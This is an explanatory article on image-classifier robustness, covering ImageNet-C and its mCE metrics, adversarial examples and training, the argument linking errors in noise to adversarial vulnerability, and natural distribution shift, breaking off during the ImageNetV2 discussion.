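# Common corruptions, natural adversarial examples and distribution shift: how worst-case and average-case robustness are related

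## What robustness means and how ImageNet-C measures it

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "toucan" or "pelican". Its robustness is the degree to which it keeps giving correct labels when images differ from the ones it learned from. Almost all current classifiers are neural networks, which are functions with millions of adjustable numbers that a training procedure tunes on labelled photographs until the outputs mostly match the labels. Such networks can do very well on the usual tests and still fail on images that someone has altered slightly to fool them, on images with ordinary noise, blur or fog, and on unaltered photographs from a slightly different source. Researchers have disagreed since 2019 about whether these failures share a cause and whether fixing one helps with the others.

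Most of the evidence comes from ImageNet, a collection of over 14 million hand-labelled photographs in more than 20,000 categories. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) documents an annual competition, begun in 2010, that used a subset with 1,000 categories and about 1.2 million training images. Every group used the same training and test sets. *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition* (2014) gives the two standard measures. Top-1 error is the share of images for which the classifier's first choice is wrong, and top-1 accuracy is the remainder. Top-5 error is the share for which the correct label is not among the classifier's five best guesses. The organisers withheld the labels of the 100,000 test images, so researchers usually test on the 50,000 validation images.

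*Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) reports that the winning top-5 error in the ImageNet challenge fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 16.4% with the network AlexNet in 2012 and 3.57% with ResNet in 2015, below the roughly 5% error of a trained human.

The training and validation images, however, came from the same collection process, so they share a distribution $\mathcal{D}$ over pairs of an image $x$ and its label $y$. Accuracy is the probability $\mathbb{P}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}(f(x)=y)$ that classifier $f$ correctly labels a new image from this distribution. High accuracy on $\mathcal{D}$ does not guarantee high accuracy on images from elsewhere. A distribution shift is a difference between the distributions of the training and test data. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) calls a shift synthetic if someone made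 it by modifying existing images, and natural if the test set consists only of unmodified images.

### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly, by searching for a change that makes a model get it wrong. An image is a list of numbers, one for each colour value of each pixel, and the change $\delta$ is a list of the same length. The size of $\delta$ is usually measured with an $\ell_p$ norm. The $\ell_2$ norm is ordinary straight-line length, the square root of the sum of squares. The $\ell_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any single number, so with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 16/255 an attacker can change every colour value by up to 16 on the usual scale from 0 to 255.

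The usual search is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, proposed as the strongest attack that uses only gradients. The attacker starts at a random point in the allowed region around the image. The next step is to compute how the model's loss $L$, a number that grows as the prediction gets worse, changes with each pixel value. The attacker then moves every value a little in the direction that raises the loss, and if the result lies outside the allowed region, pulls it back to the nearest point inside:

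$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\left(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\right)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, $\mathcal{S}$ for the set of allowed changes, $\alpha$ for the step size and $\Pi$ for the pulling back. Adversarial training builds this search into learning. Ordinary training minimises the average loss on the training images; adversarial training minimises the average loss on the worst allowed version of each image. For $n$ training images $x_i$ with labels $y_i$, the objective is

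$$\min_\theta\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\; \max_{\delta_i\in\mathcal{S}} L(\theta, x_i+\delta_i, y_i)$$

The model changes as it learns, so the search has to be repeated throughout training. Mądry and colleagues trained a network this way on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny images in ten classes, and it was 46% accurate against their strongest attacks.

However, a search that finds no adversarial examples is only weak evidence that none exist. As Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018) stress in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, any attack gives only an upper bound on a model's true worst-case accuracy, and accuracy under a better attack may be much lower.

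### The average case and the worst case

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, set this worst-case notion beside a different one. Let $C$ be a collection of corruptions, such as fog or motion blur, each with a probability that approximates how often it turns up in the world. Corruption robustness is then an expectation:

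$$\mathbb{E}_{c\sim C}\left[\mathbb{P}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}(f(c(x))=y)\right]$$

For the worst case, write $A(\delta)$ for the probability that $f$ still labels an image correctly after someone adds the change $\delta$ to it. Adversarial robustness is the minimum of that probability over all changes smaller than a budget $b$:

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_p<b}\; A(\delta)$$

Taken literally, the second formula uses the same $\delta$ for every image, because the minimum is outside the probability. But researchers usually choose a new $\delta$ for each image they attack, as in the training objective above. Adversarial robustness in this usual sense is the share of inputs for which no perturbation within the fixed distance causes an error.

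The average and the minimum can differ greatly. If one small noise pattern in a million fools a model on some image, the average hardly changes, but the image counts as a failure under the minimum. The changes to the image also differ in size, since an adversarial change has to stay within a small limit, whereas heavy snow can hide half the object.

Nobody can write down either expression for a natural shift, because there is no function $c$ to average over and no $\delta$ to bound. A new set of photographs may differ from the old one in lighting, scene composition or object types, and Taori and colleagues point out that such variations have no precise definition because nobody created them artificially. The only way to measure robustness to a natural shift is to collect another test set. ImageNetV2 was built by repeating ImageNet's collection process, and ImageNet-A by keeping photographs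 that an existing classifier got wrong.

"Robustness" therefore has no single meaning, which also matters outside research. The European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be robust, but Roth, Luz de Araujo and colleagues (2024), in *Specification Overfitting in Artificial Intelligence*, found no agreement at the policy level on how to define robustness, how to measure it or how much is enough.

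### The design of ImageNet-C

Hendrycks and Dietterich built ImageNet-C to turn the expectation over corruptions into a test that anyone can run. It applies 15 types of corruption, in four groups, to the ImageNet validation images. The noise group has Gaussian noise, which appears in low light, shot noise, which comes from the discrete nature of light, and impulse noise, the coloured specks that bit errors can cause. The blur group has defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom blur. The weather group has snow, frost, fog and brightness, and the digital group has contrast, elastic stretching, pixelation and JPEG compression. Each type has five severities, from barely visible to extreme, which gives 75 corrupted versions of every image. Where possible, the corruption also varies between images, so each foggy image has its own fog pattern. The finished images are saved as lightly compressed JPEGs,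 so an image with Gaussian noise also has some compression damage.

Models should not be trained on the 15 corruption types in ImageNet-C. The benchmark measures how well a classifier handles corruptions it was not trained on, and earlier experiments had found that a network tuned on one type of blur did not become robust to others. A model trained on the 15 types would therefore look more robust than it is. Researchers may use other training data, cropping, mirroring and other distortions such as uniform noise. Four extra corruptions are available for tuning: speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and saturation. The rule works best when researchers know what their training data contains, and Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) note in *LAION-C* that today's web-scale datasets already include blurred and compressed images.

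### Corruption Error, mCE and Relative mCE

Raw error rates are hard to average across corruptions, because some corruptions are much harder than others. AlexNet mislabels 92.3% of images under impulse noise and 56.5% under changed brightness. ImageNet-C therefore uses AlexNet as a yardstick. Write $E_{s,c}^f$ for the top-1 error of classifier $f$ under corruption $c$ at severity $s$. The Corruption Error is

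$$\mathrm{CE}_c^f = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}^f}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}^{\text{AlexNet}}}$$

and the mean Corruption Error (mCE) is the average of the 15 values, usually as a percentage. AlexNet scores 100 by construction, and lower is better. Under Gaussian noise, for example, AlexNet's average error is 88.6%. ResNet-50, a 50-layer version of ResNet, has a Corruption Error of 80 there, so it still mislabels about 71% of the noisy images.

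A low mCE can simply reflect a good classifier that makes few mistakes on anything. To isolate the damage that corruption does, Hendrycks and Dietterich subtract each network's error on clean images at every severity:

$$\text{Relative CE}_c^f = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}\left(E_{s,c}^f - E_{\text{clean}}^f\right)}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}\left(E_{s,c}^{\text{AlexNet}} - E_{\text{clean}}^{\text{AlexNet}}\right)}$$

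The Relative mCE is the ratio of a model's increase in error to AlexNet's, averaged over the 15 corruptions. Gaussian noise raises ResNet-50's error by 47 points, from 23.9% to about 71%, and AlexNet's by 45 points, from 43.5% to 88.6%. ResNet-50's error therefore rises slightly more, giving a ratio of 104%, but it still classifies noisy images much more accurately than AlexNet.

Some later work reports mCE without dividing by AlexNet's errors. *ODF-Net* (2026) does this and warns that its figures are not comparable with normalised ones. The absolute and relative versions of mCE can also rank the same models differently. *VLM-RobustBench* (2026), which extends mCE to models that take both images and text, found this again with 49 types of corruption.

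### The results of 2019

These are some of the scores that Hendrycks and Dietterich published, all in per cent, with lower values better in every column:

| Network | Clean top-1 error | mCE | Relative mCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.5 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| VGG-19 | 27.6 | 88.9 | 122.9 |
| ResNet-18 | 30.2 | 84.7 | 103.9 |
| ResNet-50 | 23.9 | 76.7 | 105.0 |
| DenseNet-121 | 25.6 | 73.4 | 92.8 |
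| ResNeXt-50 | 22.9 | 68.2 | 88.6 |
| ResNeXt-101 | 21.0 | 62.2 | 80.1 |

A network with higher clean accuracy can be less robust to corruptions. ResNet-50 is 1.7 points more accurate on clean images than DenseNet-121, a network in which layers also receive the outputs of earlier layers directly. But DenseNet-121 does better on corrupted images, with an mCE of 73.4 against 76.7 and a Relative mCE 12 points lower.

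The comparison that drew the most attention was between AlexNet and later networks up to ResNet. The mCE fell steadily over those years, but the Relative mCE did not, and Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that the gains on corrupted images came almost entirely from higher clean accuracy. The Relative mCE is a somewhat unstable measure for such a claim. JPEG compression raises AlexNet's error by only 17 points, so a larger rise in another network's error produces a very large ratio; the small network SqueezeNet scores 229 on it. ResNet-50's Relative mCE of 105 likewise averages improvements on fog (79) and brightness (62) with worse results on elastic stretching (146) and JPEG (132). The raw error rates still support the conclusion. In the published figures, error averaged over the 15 corruptions is about 79% for AlexNet and about 61% for ResNet-50, an improvement of 18 points, compared with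 nearly 20 on clean images.

That finding is out of date. It concerned networks from 2012 to 2015 trained only on ImageNet, and the DenseNets and ResNeXts in the same paper had already begun to depart from it. *DINOv3* (2025) reports an ImageNet-C score of 19.6 for a large model that learned its features from unlabelled images. ResNet-50 scores 76.7 relative to AlexNet, or about 61 as a plain error rate, so the improvement is large on either scale. The lesson of DenseNet-121 still holds. In the *DINOv3* comparison, SigLIP 2 is more accurate than the older DINOv2 on clean images (89.1% against 87.3%) but does worse on ImageNet-C (30.0 against 24.1, where lower is better).

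### ImageNet-P and adversarial logit pairing

A companion benchmark, ImageNet-P, tests stability under changes too small to trouble a person. Each validation image becomes a short sequence of more than 30 frames, in which the picture slides sideways one pixel at a time, say, or tilts or brightens a little. There are ten such perturbations. The score is the flip probability, the chance that the classifier's first choice changes from one frame to the next:

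$$\mathrm{FP}_p^f = \mathbb{P}_{x\sim\mathcal{S}_p}\left(f(x_j)\neq f(x_{j-1})\right)$$

where $\mathcal{S}_p$ is the set of sequences for perturbation $p$. For noise, where the frames do not build on each other, the comparison is with the clean first frame. The correct label plays no part in the formula, so a network that is consistently wrong scores perfectly. ResNet-18 changed its answer between neighbouring frames 15.6% of the time when the image was merely changing scale. Instability of this kind has not gone away: Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, tested six large models from OpenAI and Meta on everyday edits such as JPEG compression and brightness changes and found them generally non-robust.

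One result on Tiny ImageNet-P, the small-image version of this benchmark, bears directly on how worst-case and average-case robustness are related. It involves adversarial logit pairing, a defence that had already failed. Logits are the raw scores a network computes for every class before it picks a label. *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow, 2018) added a penalty to adversarial training that pushes the logits for a clean image and its attacked copy towards each other. The paper reported 27.9% accuracy on ImageNet under attack with a budget of 16/255, against 3.9% for its own adversarial training without the penalty.

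Four months later Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, let PGD run for up to 1,000 steps, where the original evaluation had stopped at 10, and accuracy fell to 0.6%. The penalty had sometimes made the loss surface around an image bumpier, which slowed the search without removing the adversarial examples. (The defence's inventors replied that their own figures came from different models, which they had not released.)

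Hendrycks and Dietterich nevertheless tested a public Tiny ImageNet model with this defence on their perturbations. Its predictions flipped 41% less often, in relative terms, across noise, blur, weather and digital changes. The defence was designed for worst-case robustness and largely failed to provide it, but it had apparently made the model much more stable under common perturbations. They did not propose a mechanism, and wrote that the interplay between the two problems needed better understanding.

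Part of the effect may come from extra training data. Mosbach and colleagues examined what appears to be the same model, and its accuracy fell from 31.8% to 3.6% under stronger attacks. But the model had started from a network trained on the full ImageNet, and it reached 72.0% accuracy on clean images, against 53.0% for an undefended network trained on Tiny ImageNet alone. Better networks tend to flip less even without a defence. On ImageNet-P, for example, an undefended ResNet-50 flips 42% less often than AlexNet. If the baseline in the 2019 comparison lacked the same pretraining, some of the 41% is due to the extra data and not to logit pairing.

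## The view that adversarial examples follow from errors in noise

A network can label a photograph correctly and then change its answer after an invisible adjustment. In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) argued that this follows from the mistakes networks make on images with random noise. In a space with thousands of dimensions, even a low rate of such mistakes suggests that some misclassified image lies very close to the original.

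Their argument treats both kinds of robustness as properties of one object, the error set $E$, which contains all the points in input space that the classifier gets wrong. (They assume that noise never changes the correct label, so a noisy toucan is still a toucan.) Write $p$ for the distribution of clean images, $q$ for a distribution of corrupted ones, and $d(x,E)$ for the distance from an image $x$ to the nearest error. In this notation, the average-case and worst-case measures become

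$$\text{corruption robustness} = \mathbb{P}_{x\sim q}[x\notin E], \qquad \text{adversarial robustness} = \mathbb{P}_{x\sim p}[d(x,E)>\epsilon]$$

Robustness to noise depends on the fraction of noisy images that fall in the error set, and adversarial robustness depends on the distance from clean images to that set. The question is how much the fraction constrains the distance.

### The half-space formula

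A linear classifier has a flat decision boundary. Around a clean image $x_0$, its errors fill a half-space, meaning everything on the far side of a plane at some distance $d$. Now add Gaussian noise, an independent normal random number with standard deviation $\sigma$ for each of the image's $n$ values. The noisy image is an error exactly when the noise carries it at least $d$ in the direction that leads straight to the plane. Along any single direction, Gaussian noise is itself normal with standard deviation $\sigma$, however large $n$ is. If $Z$ is a standard normal variable and $\Phi(t)$ is the probability that $Z$ falls below $t$, the error rate $\mu$ is

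$$\mu = \mathbb{P}(\sigma Z \geq d) = \Phi(-d/\sigma)$$

and solving for the distance gives

$$d = -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$$

Suppose a linear model has an error rate of 1% under noise with $\sigma=0.1$. Since $\Phi^{-1}(0.01)$ is about −2.33, the nearest error is at distance 0.23. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers (32 × 32 pixels in three colours), and noise at this level has a typical length of $\sigma\sqrt{n}$, or 5.54. So the model must also fail on some change more than 20 times smaller than the typical noise.

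The gap comes from the number of dimensions. In three dimensions, the same noise would have a typical length of 0.17, so an error at a distance of 0.23 would not be surprising. Each extra dimension makes the noise longer without increasing how far it typically moves the input towards the plane. With 3,072 dimensions, almost all of the noise is in directions that don't affect the classifier, whereas an attacker can put the whole change into the one direction that does.

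This also explains why random changes as small as adversarial ones are harmless. A random change of length 0.3 typically moves the image about 0.005 towards the plane, which is 0.23 away. *A combination of noise and bilateral filters* (2026) notes more generally that adversarial regions must have a very small volume, or a few samples of random noise would land in them. This is consistent with the half-space picture, in which errors fill half of all space but almost none of the small ball around the image.

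Under this formula, increasing the distance to the nearest error requires a far lower error rate in noise. Doubling the distance from 0.23 to 0.47 would require the error rate at $\sigma=0.1$ to fall from one in a hundred to less than two in a million. On ImageNet, changes of length 5 can still be almost imperceptible. Ford and colleagues calculate that keeping all errors further away than that requires an error rate below $10^{-15}$, even in heavy noise with $\sigma=0.6$.

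### What the isoperimetric inequality proves

Neural networks are not linear, so the formula does not automatically apply to them. A more general theorem covers error sets of any shape, but it concerns the noisy images and not the clean one. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, had already proved a bound on the average distance to the nearest error for a simple artificial dataset. Such proofs need an exact description of the data, which nobody has for photographs. Ford and colleagues avoided this problem by adding Gaussian noise to a single photograph, which produces images whose distribution is known exactly.

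The ordinary isoperimetric inequality states that a circle encloses a given area with the shortest possible fence. In the Gaussian version, half-spaces take the place of circles. Among all sets that the noise hits with probability $\mu$, a half-space has the least probability within any given distance of it. For any error set $E$, then,

$$\mathbb{P}_{x\sim q}[d(x,E)\leq\epsilon] \;\geq\; \Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(\mu)+\epsilon/\sigma\right)$$

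If $\epsilon$ equals $-\sigma\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$, the right-hand side is $\Phi(0)$, which is one half. At least half of the noisy images therefore lie within that distance of an error, and the median distance $\epsilon^*$ obeys

$$\epsilon^* \leq -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$$

with equality when $E$ is a half-space. (If $\mu$ is one half or more, the median distance is zero.) In the example above, at least half of the noisy images are within 0.23 of an error, and at least 99% are within 0.47. No choice of architecture or training method can change this except by lowering the error rate in noise.

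The theorem does not show that the clean image is close to an error. A classifier could be right about everything within 5.7 of a CIFAR-10 image and wrong about everything beyond. It would misclassify roughly 1% of noisy images at $\sigma=0.1$, and a typical noisy image, at distance 5.54 from the clean one, would be very near an error, as the theorem requires. But the clean image would be 5.7 away from its nearest error. The claim about clean images therefore depends on whether measurements show that the error sets of real networks look more like a half-space or more like the region outside a ball.

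### Measurements on real networks

For each test image, Ford and colleagues found the noise level $\sigma$ at which a network misclassified 1% of noisy copies, and then used PGD to search for the nearest error. The half-space formula predicts that this error lies $2.33\sigma$ from the image. For most images in their CIFAR-10 and ImageNet tests, the measured distance was close to this prediction. The adversarially trained network deviated most, with errors further away than predicted. They also plotted two-dimensional slices through a clean image, an error found by noise and an error found by PGD. In many slices, both errors belonged to one connected region with a nearly straight edge, though some slices were more complicated.

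To compare the networks with the theorem, they attacked 1,000 noisy copies of each image. In all five networks, the median distance to an error was already close to the largest value the theorem allows. Adversarial training had moved errors away from noisy images mainly by reducing the error rate in noise.

The match is only approximate for individual images. On one picture of a panda, an ImageNet network mislabelled 0.1% of noisy copies as a miniature poodle at $\sigma=0.08$. The formula predicts a poodle error at distance 0.246, and PGD found one at 0.189. But a search for any wrong label found an error labelled "indri" at 0.024, about a tenth of the predicted distance. PGD can also miss the nearest error, so the true distances may be shorter than the measured ones. In both cases, errors can be closer than the formula predicts, which does not weaken the claim that errors in noise come with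 nearby adversarial examples.

Newer measurements partly support this view and partly revise it. In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) took 100 CIFAR-10 test images and searched for the nearest error to each, then for the nearest error in a direction perpendicular to the first, and so on for up to 50 directions. The distance grew slowly and smoothly, which is evidence against older theories that adversarial examples are isolated points or lie on sharp spikes of the decision boundary.

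But a single flat boundary could not produce this result. Moving at right angles to the shortest path to a flat boundary means moving parallel to it, and so never reaching it. The boundary must therefore curve around the image or consist of several flat pieces, perhaps belonging to different classes. Paiton and colleagues found both positive and negative curvature at every boundary point they examined, and much less of it after adversarial training. The half-space formula estimates the distance to the nearest error reasonably well, but it underestimates how many directions lead to an error.

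The adversarially trained model that Mądry and colleagues released for MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of handwritten digits, did not fit this pattern. It resists small $\ell_\infty$ changes, but Ford and colleagues found it less accurate than an ordinary model in most kinds of noise. Its accuracy was 78.2% in Gaussian noise with $\sigma=0.3$, against 96.9% for the ordinary model, and 27.5% against 81.4% in pepper noise, which blackens random pixels. The model appears to have learned to threshold its input, turning each pixel nearly pure black or white. Thresholding removes small changes to every pixel but doesn't help against large changes to a few. It also makes the model far from linear, so the half-space formula no longer applies.

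### Noise as a treatment and as a test

If errors in noise and adversarial examples have a common source, a method that reduces one should reduce the other. Ford and colleagues compared adversarial training with Gaussian augmentation, which adds fresh Gaussian noise to the training images. Both methods improved both kinds of robustness. Adversarial training was better against attacks, and Gaussian augmentation was better against noise. On CIFAR-10-C, the small-image counterpart of ImageNet-C, they measured these accuracies (in per cent):

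| Corruption | Standard training | Adversarial training | Gaussian augmentation (σ up to 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 76.3 | 80.9 | 81.2 |
| Shot noise | 59.3 | 82.8 | 91.8 |
| Glass blur | 51.1 | 80.2 | 79.6 |
| Fog | 90.4 | 72.7 | 71.5 |
| Contrast | 92.2 | 77.0 | 58.9 |
| Contrast, highest severity | 85.7 | 55.3 | 19.4 |

The link also suggested testing defences by measuring their accuracy on images with added noise. This is much easier than computing exact adversarial robustness, which is NP-hard for each image. Ford and colleagues ran the test on several published ImageNet defences, including JPEG compression of the input, random resizing and a denoising network. Other researchers had already shown that these defences merely hid the gradients that attacks rely on. None of the defences improved accuracy in Gaussian noise, so the test would have exposed their weakness much earlier.

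Testing a defence in noise can provide a useful warning, but it cannot certify the defence. The MNIST model would fail the test even though it does resist small $\ell_\infty$ attacks. Adversarial logit pairing, which stabilised predictions but failed against stronger attacks, might well have passed a similar test.

Measured robustness to noise can depend on whether the noisy images have been compressed. Ford and colleagues tested an Inception v3 network, trained with Gaussian augmentation, on the most severe Gaussian noise. It was 57% accurate when they added the noise in memory and 10% accurate on ImageNet-C's compressed JPEG files, although people can hardly see the difference between the two. Across the five severities, augmentation raised average accuracy in Gaussian noise from 40.3% to 67.5% when the noise was added in memory, but only from 36.6% to 40.3% on the files. The network had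 apparently become robust to one precise kind of noise, and compression changed that noise enough to remove most of the benefit. Two ImageNet-C results can therefore be compared safely only if both use the same version of the images.

### Fog and contrast

The results in the table above are the most obvious objection to a general link. Adversarial training cut accuracy on the severest contrast corruption from 85.7% to 55.3%, and Gaussian augmentation did far worse. The pattern is the same for fog. Ford and colleagues reported these results themselves and concluded that researchers should test on a wide range of corruptions.

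*A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues, 2019) offers an explanation based on spatial frequency. Any image is a sum of wave patterns, from low frequencies (broad, gradual changes in brightness) to high frequencies (fine detail). Compared with natural images, Gaussian noise contains a lot of high-frequency change, while fog and contrast corruptions act mainly on low frequencies. Yin and colleagues added one wave pattern at a time to CIFAR-10 images and measured the errors. The standard network was sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies. Both adversarial training and Gaussian augmentation made networks much more robust at high frequencies and somewhat less robust at the lowest ones. The two methods appear to teach a network to ignore fine detail and rely on broad patterns, which fog disturbs.

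This cannot be the full explanation. Yin and colleagues also trained a network on "fog noise", random noise with the same frequency content as the fog corruption. The network became more robust to low-frequency waves, but its accuracy on the most severe fog fell from 74.3% to 46.3%. The fog corruption has a structure that its frequency content does not capture, so training on such noise does not make a network robust to it.

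In *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?*, Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2019) concluded that the two are independent. They trained networks on five broad ImageNet classes and scored robustness as accuracy on altered images divided by accuracy on clean ones. Adversarial training with PGD raised the score from 0.81 to 0.95 for Gaussian noise and from 0.78 to 0.94 for blur, but lowered it from 0.87 to 0.75 for contrast and from 0.89 to 0.81 for shifted images. The mean over ten perturbations stayed at 0.85.

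"Independent" is misleading here because adversarial training had large effects on several corruptions, which happened to cancel out in this selection. The benchmark would have shown a gain with more kinds of noise and a loss with more changes of lighting. Ford's theorem concerns only Gaussian noise, and the results for noise agree with it, but the relationship does not extend to corruptions in general.

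### Does adversarial training help on ImageNet-C?

Ford and colleagues could not test adversarial training on ImageNet because no suitable robust model was public. Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020), in *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, later tested two such models from other groups on the JPEG files of ImageNet-C. A standard ResNet-50 was 39.2% accurate, and the adversarially trained version was 29.1% accurate. For the larger ResNet-152, the accuracies were 45.0% and 35.0%. The gaps in accuracy were about as large when the noise corruptions were excluded, so compressed noise does not explain them.

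Much of the loss comes from lower accuracy in general. In the same paper, the adversarially trained ResNet-50 was 60.5% accurate on clean images, and the standard one was 75.2% accurate. By those figures, the adversarially trained network kept 48% of its clean accuracy under corruption and the standard network kept 52%, a much smaller difference than the one between their raw scores.

Plain Gaussian noise worked far better. Rusak and colleagues continued training a trained ResNet-50, adding noise of $\sigma=0.5$ to half of the images in each batch. Accuracy on ImageNet-C rose from 39.2% to 49.4%, with almost no loss of accuracy on clean images. Without the noise corruptions, which resemble the training noise, accuracy still rose from 42.3% to 47.1%. The noise-trained network was also more accurate under very weak attacks, with 28.1% accuracy against the standard network's 18.1% at an $\ell_\infty$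 budget of 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1. Rusak and colleagues improved the corruption results a little further by training a second network to generate the most harmful noise distribution it could find. This method trains against the worst case over noise distributions, but still averages over the individual noise samples.

Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2021), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions*, replied that such comparisons used public models whose perturbation radius nobody had tuned for corruptions. They adversarially trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with a range of $\ell_\infty$ radii. Accuracy on CIFAR-10-C was 74.5% with standard training, 82.7% with a radius of 1/255 and 73.8% with the usual 8/255, so the most adversarially robust network was not the best on corruptions. Training with the 1/255 radius lowered clean accuracy from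 95.1% to 93.3%.

Their evidence is much weaker for larger images. On ImageNet-100, a subset with every tenth ImageNet class, adversarial training with the best $\ell_\infty$ radius raised corruption accuracy only from 47.5% to 47.7%, and the best $\ell_2$ radius raised it to 48.4%. Adding Gaussian noise to half of the training images gave 55.2%, though Gaussian noise is also one of the test corruptions. On CIFAR-10, accuracy on fog and contrast still fell under every simple method they compared, including adversarial training with a well-chosen radius.

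The two papers are compatible if the benefit and harm of adversarial training grow at different rates as the radius increases. Adversarial training moves the decision boundary away from the images, which helps with noise and blur, but it also reduces clean accuracy and robustness to fog and contrast. A small radius provides much of the benefit with little harm, but at a large radius the harm catches up. On CIFAR-10, benefit and harm seem nearly balanced at 8/255. Ford's adversarially trained network gained almost five points over standard training, and Kireev's ResNet-18, with a different design and training settings, lost about one. On ImageNet, the harm clearly outweighed the benefit in the public models, and even a tuned radius gains very little.

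Kireev and colleagues also found a reason why Gaussian augmentation had given such mixed results. Gaussian noise in high dimensions almost always has nearly the same length, so training only on noisy images covers a thin shell around each photograph and not the region inside it. In their tests, a network trained entirely at $\sigma=0.05$ had its lowest loss near that noise level and did worse even when there was less noise. Keeping half of the training images clean, as Rusak and colleagues did, largely fixed the problem and raised CIFAR-10-C accuracy from 80.5% to 85.0%. Adversarial training does not have this weakness, because its search covers the whole ball around the image.

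### Why the implication runs one way

Errors under random changes imply errors under chosen ones, but a low rate of random errors does not imply safety from attack. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, gives the simplest case of the first claim, which is that the ordinary error rate never exceeds the error rate under attack, since an attacker can leave the input unchanged. Likewise, no random change within the attacker's size limit can do more damage than the worst change within that limit. Ford's argument needs more than this, because the noise has length 5.54 and the attacks have length 0.23. The geometry of high dimensions connects large random changes to small chosen ones.

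The isoperimetric inequality gives an upper bound on the distance to the nearest error but no lower bound, so an error that is rare in noise can still lie very close to a clean image.

Even without such rare errors, seemingly excellent accuracy in noise is too low to protect a network from adversarial attacks. Laugros and colleagues trained one network on all ten of their common perturbations. It kept 96% of its clean accuracy in Gaussian noise, but only 1% under a PGD attack with full access to the network. This is unsurprising, because under the half-space formula an error rate of 4% puts the nearest error less than two standard deviations of the noise away.

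Some researchers therefore aim for a goal between the two. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (Robey, 2025) describes "probabilistic robustness", which requires a network to be right on all but a small proportion of the perturbations around an image. This requirement is stricter than average accuracy and avoids many of the drawbacks of worst-case training, but it allows some adversarial examples by design.

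An artificial task shows more clearly how far noise training can go under ideal conditions. Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, trained networks on 66 million correctly labelled images of 60 × 60 pixels to decide whether a drawn curve crosses itself. The standard network was 98.75% accurate, but PGD with an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.15 reduced this to 12.86%. Training with Gaussian noise of $\sigma=0.08$ raised accuracy under the same attack to 92.84%, and most of the remaining errors were on curves that people also find hard to judge. This is the strongest experimental support for Ford's view that reducing errors in noise removes adversarial examples.

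Kindermans and Staats explain the result somewhat differently. When they allowed the attacker to change only the curve, so that the drawing process could have produced every attacked image, the standard network was still 94.8% accurate. They conclude that ordinary attacks succeed by moving images outside the set the network learned to handle, and that noise training helps because it enlarges that set. The two accounts are compatible, since noisy images also lie outside the original set.

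Training with noise gets harder as images get larger. At 120 × 120 pixels, an attack of the same strength per pixel needs a budget of 0.30, and the noise-trained network was 88.52% accurate under it. Kindermans and Staats do not expect the method to scale indefinitely, because the volume around the training images grows exponentially and covering it can take more and more data. Their task already used about 55 times as many training images as ImageNet has.

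## The view that natural shift is a problem of its own

Ford's geometric argument is about changes to a given photograph and does not cover how well classifiers do on new, unaltered pictures from another source. Most of the early evidence on such natural shifts came from two test sets, ImageNetV2 and ImageNet-A.

### Repeating ImageNet

By 2019, researchers had been comparing classifiers on the same ImageNet validation images for most of a decade. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) tested whether the progress made on those images would carry over to new ones collected in the same way. Like ImageNet's creators, they took candidate images from the photo-sharing site Flickr, and they kept to a similar range of upload dates. Paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk then viewed the images in grids of 48 and selected every one that showed a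 given class.

At least ten workers judged each image, and its selection frequency is the share of them who selected it. The grids also contained original validation images, so Recht and colleagues could estimate how often workers selected those. They then drew ten new images per class with matching selection frequencies and removed wrong labels by hand, which gave a test set of 10,000 images.

Every classifier did much worse on the new images, typically by 11 to 14 percentage points. The most accurate one fell from 82.9% to 72.2%, ResNet-152 from 78.3% to 67.0% and AlexNet from 56.5% to 44.0%. To find the cause, Recht and colleagues split the drop into three parts. Write $S$ and $S'$ for the old and new test sets, $\mathcal{D}$ and $\mathcal{D}'$ for the distributions behind them, and $L$ for a classifier's error rate:

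$$L_{S'}-L_S=\underbrace{(L_{\mathcal{D}}-L_S)}_{\text{adaptivity gap}}+\underbrace{(L_{\mathcal{D}'}-L_{\mathcal{D}})}_{\text{distribution gap}}+\underbrace{(L_{S'}-L_{\mathcal{D}'})}_{\text{generalization gap}}$$

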